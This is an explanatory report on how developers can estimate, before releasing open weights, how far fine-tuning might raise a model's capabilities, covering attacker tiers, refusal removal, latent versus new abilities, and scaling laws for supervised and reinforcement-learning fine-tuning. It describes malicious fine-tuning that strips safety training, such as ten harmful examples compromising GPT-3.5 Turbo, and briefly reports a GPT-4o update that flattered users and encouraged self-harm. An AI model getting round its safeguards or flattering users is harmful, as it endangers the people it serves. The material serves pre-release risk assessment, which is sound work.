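# Estimating how much fine-tuning changes a model's capabilities before release

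## What has to be estimated, and why before release

A developer that publishes an AI model's weights lets anyone download the model, run it and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. Companies use fine-tuning to turn a general language model into a legal or medical assistant, but a stranger can use it to remove the model's refusals or teach it something the developer deliberately left out. Before release, while the developer still holds the only copies, it can estimate how much fine-tuning could change what the model can do. Developers worry most about abilities that would help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

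### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a very large formula that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The numbers in this formula are called weights, or parameters. Training gradually adjusts them until the predictions fit the training text, and the result is a file of weights. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has about 379 billion parameters and is a 758-gigabyte download.

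The K2 team also published an unusually full account of the stages. Pre-training ran over 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature. It used most of the computing power and gave the model most of its knowledge. Mid-training added about 1.9 trillion tokens, chosen more carefully and with more long documents, reasoning and coding. In the last 13.3 days of training, the team taught five groups of skills separately by reinforcement learning, merged the results into one model, and repaired the remaining gaps with demonstrations. The team calls only this last stage "post-training", though the term can also cover everything after pre-training.

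The developer has already paid to train the model on trillions of tokens, so someone who downloads the weights only has to pay for fine-tuning, which costs little by comparison.

### Three ways to fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts together with the answers the model should give. The training algorithm raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. It does this by minimising −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the prompt and yₜ is the answer's token at position t.

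Reinforcement learning doesn't require written answers. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the successful ones more likely. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) sorts the methods by grader, which is either a second model trained on human preferences or a program, such as a unit test that checks whether code works. Both kinds of method need some successful attempts to reward.

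Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can do either kind of training with relatively little hardware. It keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and learns a small correction, W′ = W + γBA, where B and A are thin matrices, γ is a constant, and the "rank" is the narrow dimension that B and A share. For Llama-3.1-8B, a rank-1 adapter (the full set of B and A matrices) has about 3 million parameters, compared with the model's 8 billion. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, full fine-tuning usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the same model, whereas LoRA takes only slightly more than running it. Anyone able to run a model therefore has nearly enough hardware to fine-tune it.

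Adapters don't always match full fine-tuning, which matters for forecasting. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites experiments on Llama-2-7B in which adapters of rank 16 and 64 trailed full fine-tuning on code and mathematics. Adapters of rank 256 caught up when trained on instructions but still trailed in continued pre-training, which uses large amounts of new text. In reinforcement learning, adapters do almost as well as full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines matched it at rank 1, and explains that 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each, at one bit of information per attempt, provide 320,000 bits, far less than 3 million parameters can hold. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) reports similar parity for training on human preferences.

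### A subtraction, and an attacker

The quantity to estimate is a model's test score after fine-tuning minus its score before. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) computes this difference for the task the trainer is teaching and, separately, as an average over abilities the model already had, because the two can move in opposite directions.

How much fine-tuning changes a model's score depends on who does it, so an estimate has to specify their skill, data and budget. For example, it might give the change in score on a particular test if three experienced engineers fine-tuned the model on the published literature with $20,000 of rented computing.

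Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguish four kinds of actor:

- Ordinary users leave the weights alone and rely on published tricks for getting round refusals.
- Skilled developers have a single machine's worth of computing and public LoRA tools.
- Professional teams can fine-tune the whole model and build software agents around it.
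- Well-resourced actors have money, private data and expertise comparable to the developer's own.

Attackers in one tier can use work from another. A professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model, which an ordinary user can then download. An estimate for the least skilled attacker therefore has to include whatever more skilled people are likely to share.

There is also no agreed unit for the budget. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, list tokens, training steps, compute and effort among the measures in use. The choice affects how robust a safeguard seems. Surviving thousands of training steps may seem impressive, but Casper and colleagues point out that such a run may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. It is unclear whether suitable training data is hard enough to get to slow an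 attacker down, which is a good reason to state the data needed separately from the money.

### Four parts of one score change

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 questions about troubleshooting laboratory procedures. Each question needs a short written answer, so lucky guesses are rare. The model gets 60 right and 90 wrong, and refuses 50. A hired team fine-tunes a copy, and the copy gets 108 right. The score has risen 24 percentage points, from 30% to 54%.

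To divide up the gain, the team removes the refusals from another copy of the original model with as little training as possible. That copy correctly answers 26 of the 50 refused questions, which leaves 114 questions without a right answer. The team then lets the copy try each of these 64 times, with better prompts. The fully fine-tuned model gets 30 of the 114 right. The copy answered 18 of those 30 correctly at least once and never answered the other 12 correctly. The fully fine-tuned model also gets 8 of the 60 questions that the original model answered correctly wrong.

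| Part of the change | Questions | Points | Main way to predict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals that disappear | +26 | +13 | Remove the refusals and retest |
| Latent capability brought out | +18 | +9 | Many attempts and better prompts on the original model |
| New knowledge or skill added | +12 | +6 | Trial training, or curves fitted to smaller runs |
| Abilities lost | −8 | −4 | Retest old abilities under several training settings |
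| Total | +48 | +24 | |

In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) count answers item by item in this way because an average shows only the net result. For multiple-choice tests, they also subtract the changes that guessing alone would produce. They caution that a change from wrong to right often reflects better elicitation (a better way of drawing out what the model could already do), and the same caution applies here.

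Whether a capability counts as latent or new depends on how thoroughly one searches for it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's "accessible support" as the behaviour it can produce in practice within a finite budget. With 16 attempts per question instead of 64, some of the 18 latent answers in the example would have counted as new.

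The gain from removing **refusals** is the easiest part to predict. It cannot exceed the number of questions the model refused, and the developer can measure it directly by fine-tuning the model to stop refusing, as an attacker would.

Estimating **latent capability** requires searching for it in the unmodified model. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. Given 64 attempts at each, the original model solved all 29. Repeated sampling before training would have shown that the model could solve these problems, but not how reliably it would solve them after training.

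**New knowledge or skill** depends on what the attacker supplies, and testing the original model can mislead. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) taught three small models to rotate a five-digit string and to add three to its first digit. The test problems chained two to four of these operations. Models that had learned only the rotation scored zero before and after reinforcement learning. Models that had mastered both operations separately, but had never seen them chained, also scored zero beforehand, even with 64 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, two of the three stayed at zero, while Gemma-3-1B rose to 48%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once before training began, which gave the algorithm something to reward. When Qu first showed the models 300 worked examples of chained operations, the same reinforcement learning brought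 all three to 87% or more. The tasks are toys, but the result matters for forecasting because a few hundred well-chosen examples can decide whether a large gain happens at all.

There is also evidence outside toy settings that training can add skill. In *KARL* (2026), a search agent trained by reinforcement learning scored higher with two attempts than its base model did with sixteen. But sixteen attempts is few, and more might have shown that part of the gain was already latent in the base model.

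**Lost abilities** depend heavily on training settings. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on nutrition questions, the model Qwen3-8B acknowledged that a query was not about food in 10.7% of cases, down from 99.6%. Such losses can also make a model worse at a dangerous task if the task needs general abilities alongside the new one. But when Joshi and colleagues compared two settings for teaching a model to use software tools, the gentler one preserved 9.27 points more of the model's earlier abilities, while results on the new task differed by about one percentage point. A capable attacker will look for the gentler setting, so a developer who counts on clumsy training to weaken the model will underestimate what it can do after fine-tuning.

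### Why the estimate cannot wait

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a model that ran on its own servers. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous one. It could not withdraw gpt-oss-120b in the same way, because it had published the weights, which users were downloading more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop offering the weights but cannot recall copies that users already have. A corrected version helps only those who choose to install it, and anyone running the model can remove filters that are separate from the weights.

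Attackers' methods also keep improving after a model's weights are fixed. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a technique discovered after deployment may show that a model was released with too few safeguards. The estimate for an open-weight model therefore has to allow for methods nobody has tried yet.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an interface without giving them the weights. This does not make the model's safeguards any harder to remove. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's interface, costing less than $0.20, compromised its safety training. The paper concludes that restricting open weights leaves the more basic weakness untouched. That is fair as a point about trained refusals, but it gives too little weight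 to what a host can do afterwards. A host can correct a bad estimate because it can inspect the uploaded data, monitor how customers use the fine-tuned model, close an account or withdraw the model. Casper and colleagues suggest offering a fine-tuning interface before publishing the weights, with few limits on the training data, so that the developer can see realistic misuse while it can still change its plans.

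### Central forecasts and worst cases

Because every downloader may train the model differently, Tse and colleagues advise developers to consider a distribution of later versions. A central forecast estimates the middle of that distribution, which is the gain a typical fine-tuner would get, while a worst-case estimate is the most that the ablest attacker could gain within the stated budget. If ten hired teams with equal budgets produced gains of between 9 and 24 points, with a median of 15, the central forecast would be 15 and the worst case at least 24. The worst case matters more for dangerous abilities because one successful team can give its model to everyone else. To decide whether to release the model, developers also need to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds beyond what existing models already allow.

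An ordinary test of the finished model gives only a lower bound on the worst case. The worst case is the maximum over every prompt someone could write and, with open weights, every change someone could make to the weights. An ordinary test tries only some of those prompts and none of those changes, so its result cannot exceed that maximum. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) makes this argument about all testing that varies only a model's inputs. In the invented example, the ordinary test gave 30%, but 54% was achievable.

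*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for worst-case assessments of open weights to include malicious fine-tuning, meaning fine-tuning for harmful use. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this with OpenAI's gpt-oss in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Tse and colleagues say such trials give tighter upper bounds. Strictly, they give a higher lower bound, because a team with better data or another month might get further. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise notes that testers still struggle to evaluate reliably how robust safeguards are.

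The developer has to estimate how far the worst case exceeds the best trial result, without observing that gap. In its paper, Google DeepMind proposes the effort a motivated bad actor would make as the standard, but acknowledges that some further improvement is always possible and does not say how much effort is enough. Where scores rise smoothly with the amount of training, a developer can at least fit a curve to small runs and extrapolate to larger training budgets than it has tried.

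## Scaling laws for supervised fine-tuning

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to a set of training runs, that predicts a model's loss from quantities such as its size or the amount of training data. Supervised fine-tuning minimises loss, which is averaged here over the tokens of answers held out of the training set. Loss is measured in nats, and e^(−loss) is the probability that the model typically gives the correct token. A loss of 3.5 nats corresponds to about 3%, and 1.8 nats to about 17%.

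To forecast the loss of a large fine-tuning run, a developer can train copies of the model on 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 examples and measure each copy's loss on the same test set. The simplest formula for the results is L(D) = A/D^β + E. D is the number of examples, E is the floor that the loss approaches with unlimited data, β sets how fast the loss falls towards that floor, and A sets the height of the curve. The developer fits A, β and E to the measured losses, then puts the large run's D into the formula. If E is zero, the curve is a straight line on logarithmic axes, and every doubling of the data cuts the loss by the same percentage.

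The formulas below keep each paper's own letters, so α and β change meaning from one to the next.

### Pre-training as extra data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, asked how much fine-tuning data pre-training is worth. They trained language models of many sizes on Python code, some from scratch and some after pre-training on English text. For each pre-trained model, they worked out how much more Python a model of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. This "effective data transferred", D_T, followed the formula

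D_T = k(D_F)^α(N)^β

where D_F is the fine-tuning data in characters, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that encode vocabulary and position), and k, α and β are fitted constants. For the move from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. With 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, the formula gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, or 475 times the fine-tuning data. The paper's graph of measured losses puts the ratio nearer 1,000, so the formula gets the order of magnitude right in this case.

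A model ten times larger benefits 2.4 times as much from pre-training, so starting from a larger model gives better results with a fixed, small dataset. When half of the pre-training text was code in other programming languages, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, meaning that pre-training helped far more when Python data was scarce, but this advantage faded faster as more was added.

Hernandez and colleagues tested only next-token prediction on raw Python files, and they limited their scaling law to small datasets. When there was plenty of Python data to fine-tune on, their smallest pre-trained models did worse than models trained from scratch, an effect they named ossification.

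Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, measured a related effect in more than 450 runs. They trained models on D₁ tokens of web text and then on D₂ tokens of new material, and found

L(D₁, D₂) = A·D₁^(−α₁)·D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ log D₁) + E

where L is the loss after the second stage and the other letters are positive constants. The exponent on D₂ shrinks towards zero as D₁ grows, so the longer a model has pre-trained, the less each further token improves it. Dropping the α₃ term raised the error on left-out runs by a third for code and by four-fifths for mathematics. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) had proposed a rival formula, L = (G + A·p^(−α))·f^(−β) + E, where p is pre-training tokens plus one, f is the number of fine-tuning examples, and G is the part of the gap that no amount of pre-training closes. Liew and Kato tried that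 shape as well, and it fitted about as badly as their own law without α₃. Their second stage is continued pre-training, typically on billions of tokens, and they warn that instruction datasets of a few million tokens are harder to analyse.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) directly fits the gain from fine-tuning, Δℓ, which it defines as the loss before fine-tuning minus the best loss after it. This is the before-and-after subtraction described earlier, using loss instead of a test score. The paper finds Δℓ = aT^b + c, where T is the number of pre-training steps and a, b and c are constants. A developer could fine-tune checkpoints saved during pre-training, fit this curve to the results, and forecast the finished model's gain before the run ends.

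### Data and model size together

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, fine-tuned models of 1 to 16 billion parameters to translate and summarise. They proposed the multiplicative law

L̂(X, D_f) = A · (1/X^α) · (1/D_f^β) + E

where L̂ is the predicted loss, D_f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and X is one other factor: model size, pre-training data or the number of trainable parameters in an adapter. A, E, α and β depend on the task. The part of the loss above the floor E is the reducible loss, and because the two terms multiply, a hundredfold increase in data cuts it by the same percentage in a small model as in a large one.

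Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to some of the runs and used it to predict the rest. For English–German translation with varying model size, the average error was 0.0048, compared with 0.0079 for a formula that adds the two terms. When the amount of pre-training data varied instead, the two formulas did equally well. The law's predictions were far off for some 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese models. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unstable pre-training of the 16-billion-parameter model and to having only four smaller sizes to fit, which is about as many as most developers could afford.

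In a larger test from Apple, *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) ran 1,500 fine-tunings on 12 kinds of text, using models with up to 1.27 billion parameters and up to 30 million tokens of fine-tuning data. The multiplicative law fitted well, with relative errors mostly around 1%, but the data exponent β ranged from 0.01 for general web text to 0.19 for mathematics problems. At 0.01, a hundred times more data removes 4.5% of the reducible loss, and at 0.19 it removes 58%. The same formula therefore applies to different kinds of text, but its constants have to be estimated for each one.

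Bethune and colleagues also fitted a law for lost abilities:

L_pt = L⁰_pt + A·D_ft^β / ((1 + B·p)·N)^α + E

L⁰_pt and L_pt are the losses on pre-training text before and after fine-tuning, D_ft is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is model size, and p is the share of pre-training text mixed into the fine-tuning data. Setting p to 1% prevented most of the forgetting and barely affected learning of the new material. An attacker can also prevent most of the forgetting by mixing in ordinary web text.

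More recent work at the AI infrastructure company Baseten supports the idea that the effects of data and model size on loss multiply. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tripled the data from 5,000 to 15,000 examples for Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. At all three sizes, loss fell by about 20% on a property-leasing task and about 8% on a security task. For continued pre-training, *Optimal Splitting of Language Models from Mixtures to Specialized Domains* (2026) fitted a law to models below 2.7 billion parameters and predicted the losses of 2.7-billion-parameter models almost perfectly. So extrapolation across model sizes can work well when the same team controls the data and training settings throughout.

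### The slow first phase

Fine-tuning datasets are often much smaller than the ones in these experiments. *Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (Lin, Huang and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned 30 models on 200 to 1.6 million examples. On logarithmic axes, the loss fell slowly at first as the number of examples grew, then more steeply, and then along the straight line that a power law predicts. The paper calls the slow part the "pre-power phase". A plain power law with a floor cannot reproduce it, because its slope on these axes can only flatten as data grows.

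Their explanation is that the model has already learned something about the task from pre-training, so the first few hundred examples add little. The rectified law builds this in:

L̂(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

D is the number of fine-tuning examples, D_l is the "pre-learned data size", β reflects how hard the task is to learn, B adjusts the initial loss, and E is the loss with unlimited data. While D^β is small compared with D_l, adding examples hardly changes the denominator. Once D^β is much larger, the formula behaves like a plain power law. Across all models and tasks, the average fitting error fell from 0.036 to 0.007 with the same number of fitted constants. *LENSLLM* (2025) later proposed a theory of when the switch between the two phases happens.

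### A worked fit

Lin and colleagues published their measured losses, so we can compare the two laws on real data. The example below uses GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, fine-tuned on FLAN, a large collection of instructions and answers. We fit both laws to only the seven smallest runs, which have 200 to 12,800 examples. We then predict the loss of the run with 1,638,400 examples, 128 times as many as in the largest fitted run.

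For the plain law, the best floor is zero, because a positive floor would make the curve flatten on logarithmic axes as D grows, while the measured losses fall more steeply. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven losses gives L = 5.74/D^0.0484, which predicts 2.87 at the target. Fitting the rectified law with E = 0 gives B = 284.6, D_l = 59.4 and β = 0.321. At the target, D^0.321 is 98.8, so the prediction is 284.6/(59.4 + 98.8) = 1.80.

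| Examples | Measured loss | Plain law | Rectified law, E = 0 | Rectified law, E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.39 | 4.44 | 4.39 | 4.39 |
| 1,600 | 4.06 | 4.02 | 4.06 | 4.06 |
| 12,800 | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.55 | 3.55 |
| 102,400 (not in fit) | 2.69 | 3.28 | 2.85 | 2.88 |
| 1,638,400 (not in fit) | 1.79 | 2.87 | 1.80 | 2.02 |

Between 12,800 examples and the target, the loss fell by 1.76 nats. The plain law would have predicted a fall of 0.68, little more than a third of that. Underestimating the benefit of further training is the dangerous kind of error for a release decision. There is a warning sign in the small runs, where the plain law is too high at both ends and too low in the middle, which means that the real curve is bending downwards.

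The rectified law's near-perfect prediction was partly luck. A floor of zero (E = 0) would mean that unlimited data makes the model certain of every token, which is impossible for ordinary language. Setting E to 1 fits the seven runs equally well, with the two curves less than 0.01 apart at each run, but predicts 2.02 at the target. Small runs therefore provide almost no information about the floor. Even with E = 0, the rectified law's prediction was 0.16 too high at 102,400 examples.

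The correction hardly matters for some models. The plain law, fitted in the same way to the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT-6.7b, predicts a loss of 1.71 at the target, and the measured loss was 1.70. OPT-6.7b's loss had already fallen to 2.02 after 200 examples, and Lin and colleagues observed that almost all their models had left the slow phase once their loss was below 2.2. Models stayed in the slow phase longer on harder tasks. If a dangerous subject that the developer filtered out of pre-training behaves like a hard task, small trial runs on it could show little improvement and falsely reassure the developer.

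Lin and colleagues' own forecasting method drops the smallest runs and draws a straight line through the rest. After training the 30 models on 1/512 of the data, they used it to predict how the models would rank by final loss. The correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.91 for writing news headlines but 0.46 for FLAN. They acknowledge that the method is less accurate when every available run is still in the slow phase.

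A developer also has to choose which small runs to pay for. *SLDBench v2* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave eight AI agent systems 30 forecasting problems that a standard power law fits poorly. When the agents had to select and pay for experiments themselves instead of receiving all the results, their prediction errors were 1.5 to 4.7 times as large. The choice of formula is also unsettled. *Can Language Models Discover Scaling Laws?* (Lin, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches for formulas and fits them to data from earlier experiments. The project page, *SLDBench & SLDAgent*, lists fine-tuning loss among the tasks and reports that the agent's formulas extrapolate more accurately than established human-made laws.

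### LoRA and cheaper methods

Zhang and colleagues found that LoRA also follows the multiplicative law, usually with a smaller data exponent than full fine-tuning, so full fine-tuning usually gains more from additional data. Raising the adapter's rank hardly helped. The exponent on adapter size was well below 0.01, and even if it were 0.01, going from rank 4 to rank 128 would remove only 3.4% of the reducible loss.

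O'Neill and colleagues made 72 matched comparisons of full fine-tuning and LoRA. Full fine-tuning was at least as good in all of them, but LoRA typically achieved 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Gains from higher rank levelled off at about 64. These runs used 5,000 examples each, and larger datasets can exceed what a small adapter can store, as Thinking Machines also cautions. Baseten (2025) found that on a clinical note-writing task, adapters of rank 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000 examples, while rank 8 kept up. A developer who fits a curve with very small adapters could therefore mistake the adapter's limit for the model's, and an attacker could exceed that limit by raising the rank.

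Fine-tuning methods that use less memory seem to follow similar curves. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (Zheng, Cerisara and colleagues, 2025) studied QLoRA, which trains adapters on a compressed copy of the model, and ladder side-tuning, which trains a small network alongside the frozen model. The ladder method can fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 12 gigabytes of memory. The paper fitted the loss as L(C) = B/C^λ + E, where C is training compute, λ is the rate of improvement, and B and E are constants. The best estimates of λ were between 0.22 and 0.27 for both methods, but for the ladder method on the 7-billion-parameter model, the 95% interval ran from 0.10 to 0.48. Across that interval, a hundredfold increase in compute would remove between 37% and 89% of the reducible loss, B/C^λ. The datasets in these fits differed only fivefold in size, which is too narrow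 a range to support extrapolating that far.

### When the fine-tuner is an unknown attacker

All these forecasts assume that the forecaster knows the data, keeps the training settings fixed and cares about loss. An attacker undermines each assumption to a different degree.

Not knowing the data is the largest source of error when a developer predicts the loss an attacker could reach by fine-tuning. In O'Neill and colleagues' experiments, the choice of dataset explained 56% to 87% of the variation in final loss, while learning rate and batch size explained at most 7% each. Much of this effect came from large differences in answer length between their four datasets, but a developer doesn't know the length of an attacker's answers either. *A Scaling Law for Token Efficiency in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that how much a model learns from a dataset depends on the dataset's make-up as well as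 its total number of tokens.

Attackers can also select their data. *Perplexity-Aware Data Scaling Law* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) scored medical and general texts by how poorly the model predicted them, used those scores to predict which subsets would improve it most, and got better benchmark results from the chosen subsets. A curve fitted to randomly drawn examples would underestimate the gains of an attacker who selects data this carefully.

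A shortage of directly relevant material does not set a firm limit either. *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2025) combines the transfer law with the power law, predicting the loss in domain i as C_i·(N_i + k_i·|D_∖i|^α_i)^(−β_i) + E_i. N_i is the amount of data from domain i, |D_∖i| is the amount from all other domains, k_i and α_i determine how much that other data is worth, and C_i, β_i and E_i correspond to A, β and E in the plain law. An attacker with few documents on a dangerous procedure could supplement them with textbooks from neighbouring fields. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) extends the rectified law to text written by other models, which an attacker could generate in large quantities.

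Training settings are a smaller problem, at least for supervised fine-tuning. O'Neill and colleagues found that a single LoRA learning rate worked almost as well as tuning the rate for each model, across models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, so a competent attacker and a competent developer should get similar results from similar data. The remaining differences mostly favour the attacker, who can keep experimenting after release. *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026) reports that increasing the constant that multiplies an adapter's correction gives lower losses than tuning the learning rate alone. O'Neill and colleagues saw no benefit from changing that constant, but they varied it at only one learning rate. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) uses a power law to convert the benefit of a better recipe into an equivalent amount of extra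 data, and a developer could allow for future recipes in the same way.

The best settings can also change with dataset size. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that LoRA tolerates larger batches when it has more data, so settings tuned on small runs may not suit the large run that those small runs are meant to predict. *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models* (2025) includes the learning-rate schedule and the difference between old and new data in its scaling law. This helps a developer plan its own run, but the developer doesn't know what schedule or data an attacker would use.

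The third assumption, that loss is the outcome of interest, holds only in narrow conditions. O'Neill and colleagues found that when the model, task and method were fixed, runs with lower loss generally got better marks from an AI judge of the finished work. The pattern did not hold across model families. On some tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but got worse marks. It also did not hold when they trained repeatedly on the same 5,000 examples. Loss was lowest after about two passes and then rose, by 40% to 120% on the harder tasks, while the judged quality held steady or improved through eight passes. A developer who stops each trial run at the lowest loss may therefore miss the version that does the task best. Turning a predicted loss into a predicted test score also requires a second fitted relationship, which has its own errors.

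Some changes an attacker wants also take too little data for these curves to capture. Lin and colleagues' smallest runs used 200 examples, whereas ten were enough to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Scaling laws are more useful when a model learns new material gradually. A developer can then fit a curve to each of several stand-in datasets, including carefully selected ones, and plan around the curve that falls fastest. That curve can be used to forecast, for example, the loss after a million examples if the attacker's data is about as useful as the best stand-in. The developer has to judge separately how likely an attacker is to have such data.

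## Predicting gains from reinforcement learning

Forecasting gains from reinforcement learning requires a different curve from the one used for supervised fine-tuning, because reinforcement learning raises a success rate towards a ceiling instead of lowering a loss towards a floor. When the grader marks each attempt right or wrong, the usual measure is the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. It cannot exceed 100% and often levels off well below that. Researchers plot the pass rate against computing time instead of the number of examples, because a trainer can reuse the same problems many times and most of the computing goes into having the model attempt them.

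### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to study how pass rates grow. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.) They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute used, R(C) is the pass rate after using that much compute, and R₀ is the pass rate before training starts. A is the ceiling on the pass rate, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. When B is 1, reaching 90% of the eventual gain takes 81 times as much compute as reaching 10%. When B is 1.7, it takes about 13 times as much.

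In the main experiments, Khatri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Every 100 training steps, the model attempted each of 1,000 held-out problems 16 times. They usually left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit, because the pass rate rises quickly at first and only later follows the sigmoid. In their largest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. For Llama-4 Scout, a larger model, a curve fitted up to 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. The forecasts were therefore accurate at two to three times the compute covered by the fit. Three repeats of a smaller run gave ceilings that varied by at most 1.5 percentage points, and Khatri and colleagues suggest a margin of error of 2 points.

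Each forecast applies to one training recipe, and a better recipe can have a higher ceiling. Computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and allowing longer answers raised it from 61% to 64.5% in another. Some recipes that led at small budgets had lower ceilings, and others became unstable, including one based on the widely used algorithm GRPO that broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours. A developer who forecasts from a mediocre recipe could therefore badly underestimate what a skilled attacker could achieve. This danger is smaller in supervised fine-tuning, where training settings matter less.

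### When only the early part is visible

Khatri and colleagues made these forecasts after seeing at least a third of each run. A developer trying to predict what a well-funded attacker could do may have seen much less.

Their largest run had a fitted ceiling of 64.5%, a midpoint of 10,909 GPU-hours and a steepness of 1.70. Suppose the pass rate starts at 25% and a developer's run follows the same curve but stops at 8,000 GPU-hours, with measurements at 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000. We can then set the ceiling to 55% or 80% instead and fit the midpoint and steepness to those three measurements. The table shows the pass rate on each curve.

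| GPU-hours | Ceiling 55% | Ceiling 64.5% | Ceiling 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.2% |
| 4,000 | 31.2% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| 8,000 | 39.6% | 39.7% | 39.7% |
| 16,000 (not in fit) | 48.3% | 51.0% | 53.6% |
| 100,000 (not in fit) | 54.7% | 63.6% | 77.3% |

At the three measured points, the curves differ by at most 0.2 percentage points. With 16 attempts at each of 1,000 problems, the standard error from chance alone can be nearly 0.4 points, so the developer could not tell the curves apart. But at 100,000 GPU-hours, they differ by almost 23 points. On a logarithmic scale of compute, a sigmoid starts to flatten only after its midpoint, and this trial stopped before reaching it. Running the trial until each doubling of compute adds less than the previous one would narrow the range considerably.

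The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law to their largest run. It gave a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and 74% when they dropped everything before 5,000 GPU-hours. The sigmoid gave 64.5% both times, and the run levelled off near 65%.

The sigmoid isn't always the best choice, however. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared it with a log-linear law, R(C) = R₀ + b·log(C/C_ref), where b is the rate of improvement and C_ref is a reference amount of compute. Under this law, every doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so there is no ceiling. They trained the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B-Base once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics with some coding problems. Over the first 200 steps, the two formulas were often nearly indistinguishable.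 When they extended both runs to step 350, almost doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law than to the sigmoid, but the mixed run levelled off and the log-linear law overestimated its score.

The forecasts by Cheng and colleagues were reliable for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues tested mainly on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. The curves are least dependable when an attacker has no automatic grader for a dangerous task and instead trains on a related subject, hoping that the skill will carry over.

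### Does the training add abilities?

A developer could avoid much of this extrapolation if the original model's answers set a limit on the gain. Whether they do depends on what reinforcement learning changes, which is disputed. Some argue that it only sharpens a model, making it more reliably produce correct answers that it already produced occasionally, while others argue that it can also add abilities.

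Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 256 attempts, that chance is 92% if p is 1% and 23% if p is 0.1%.

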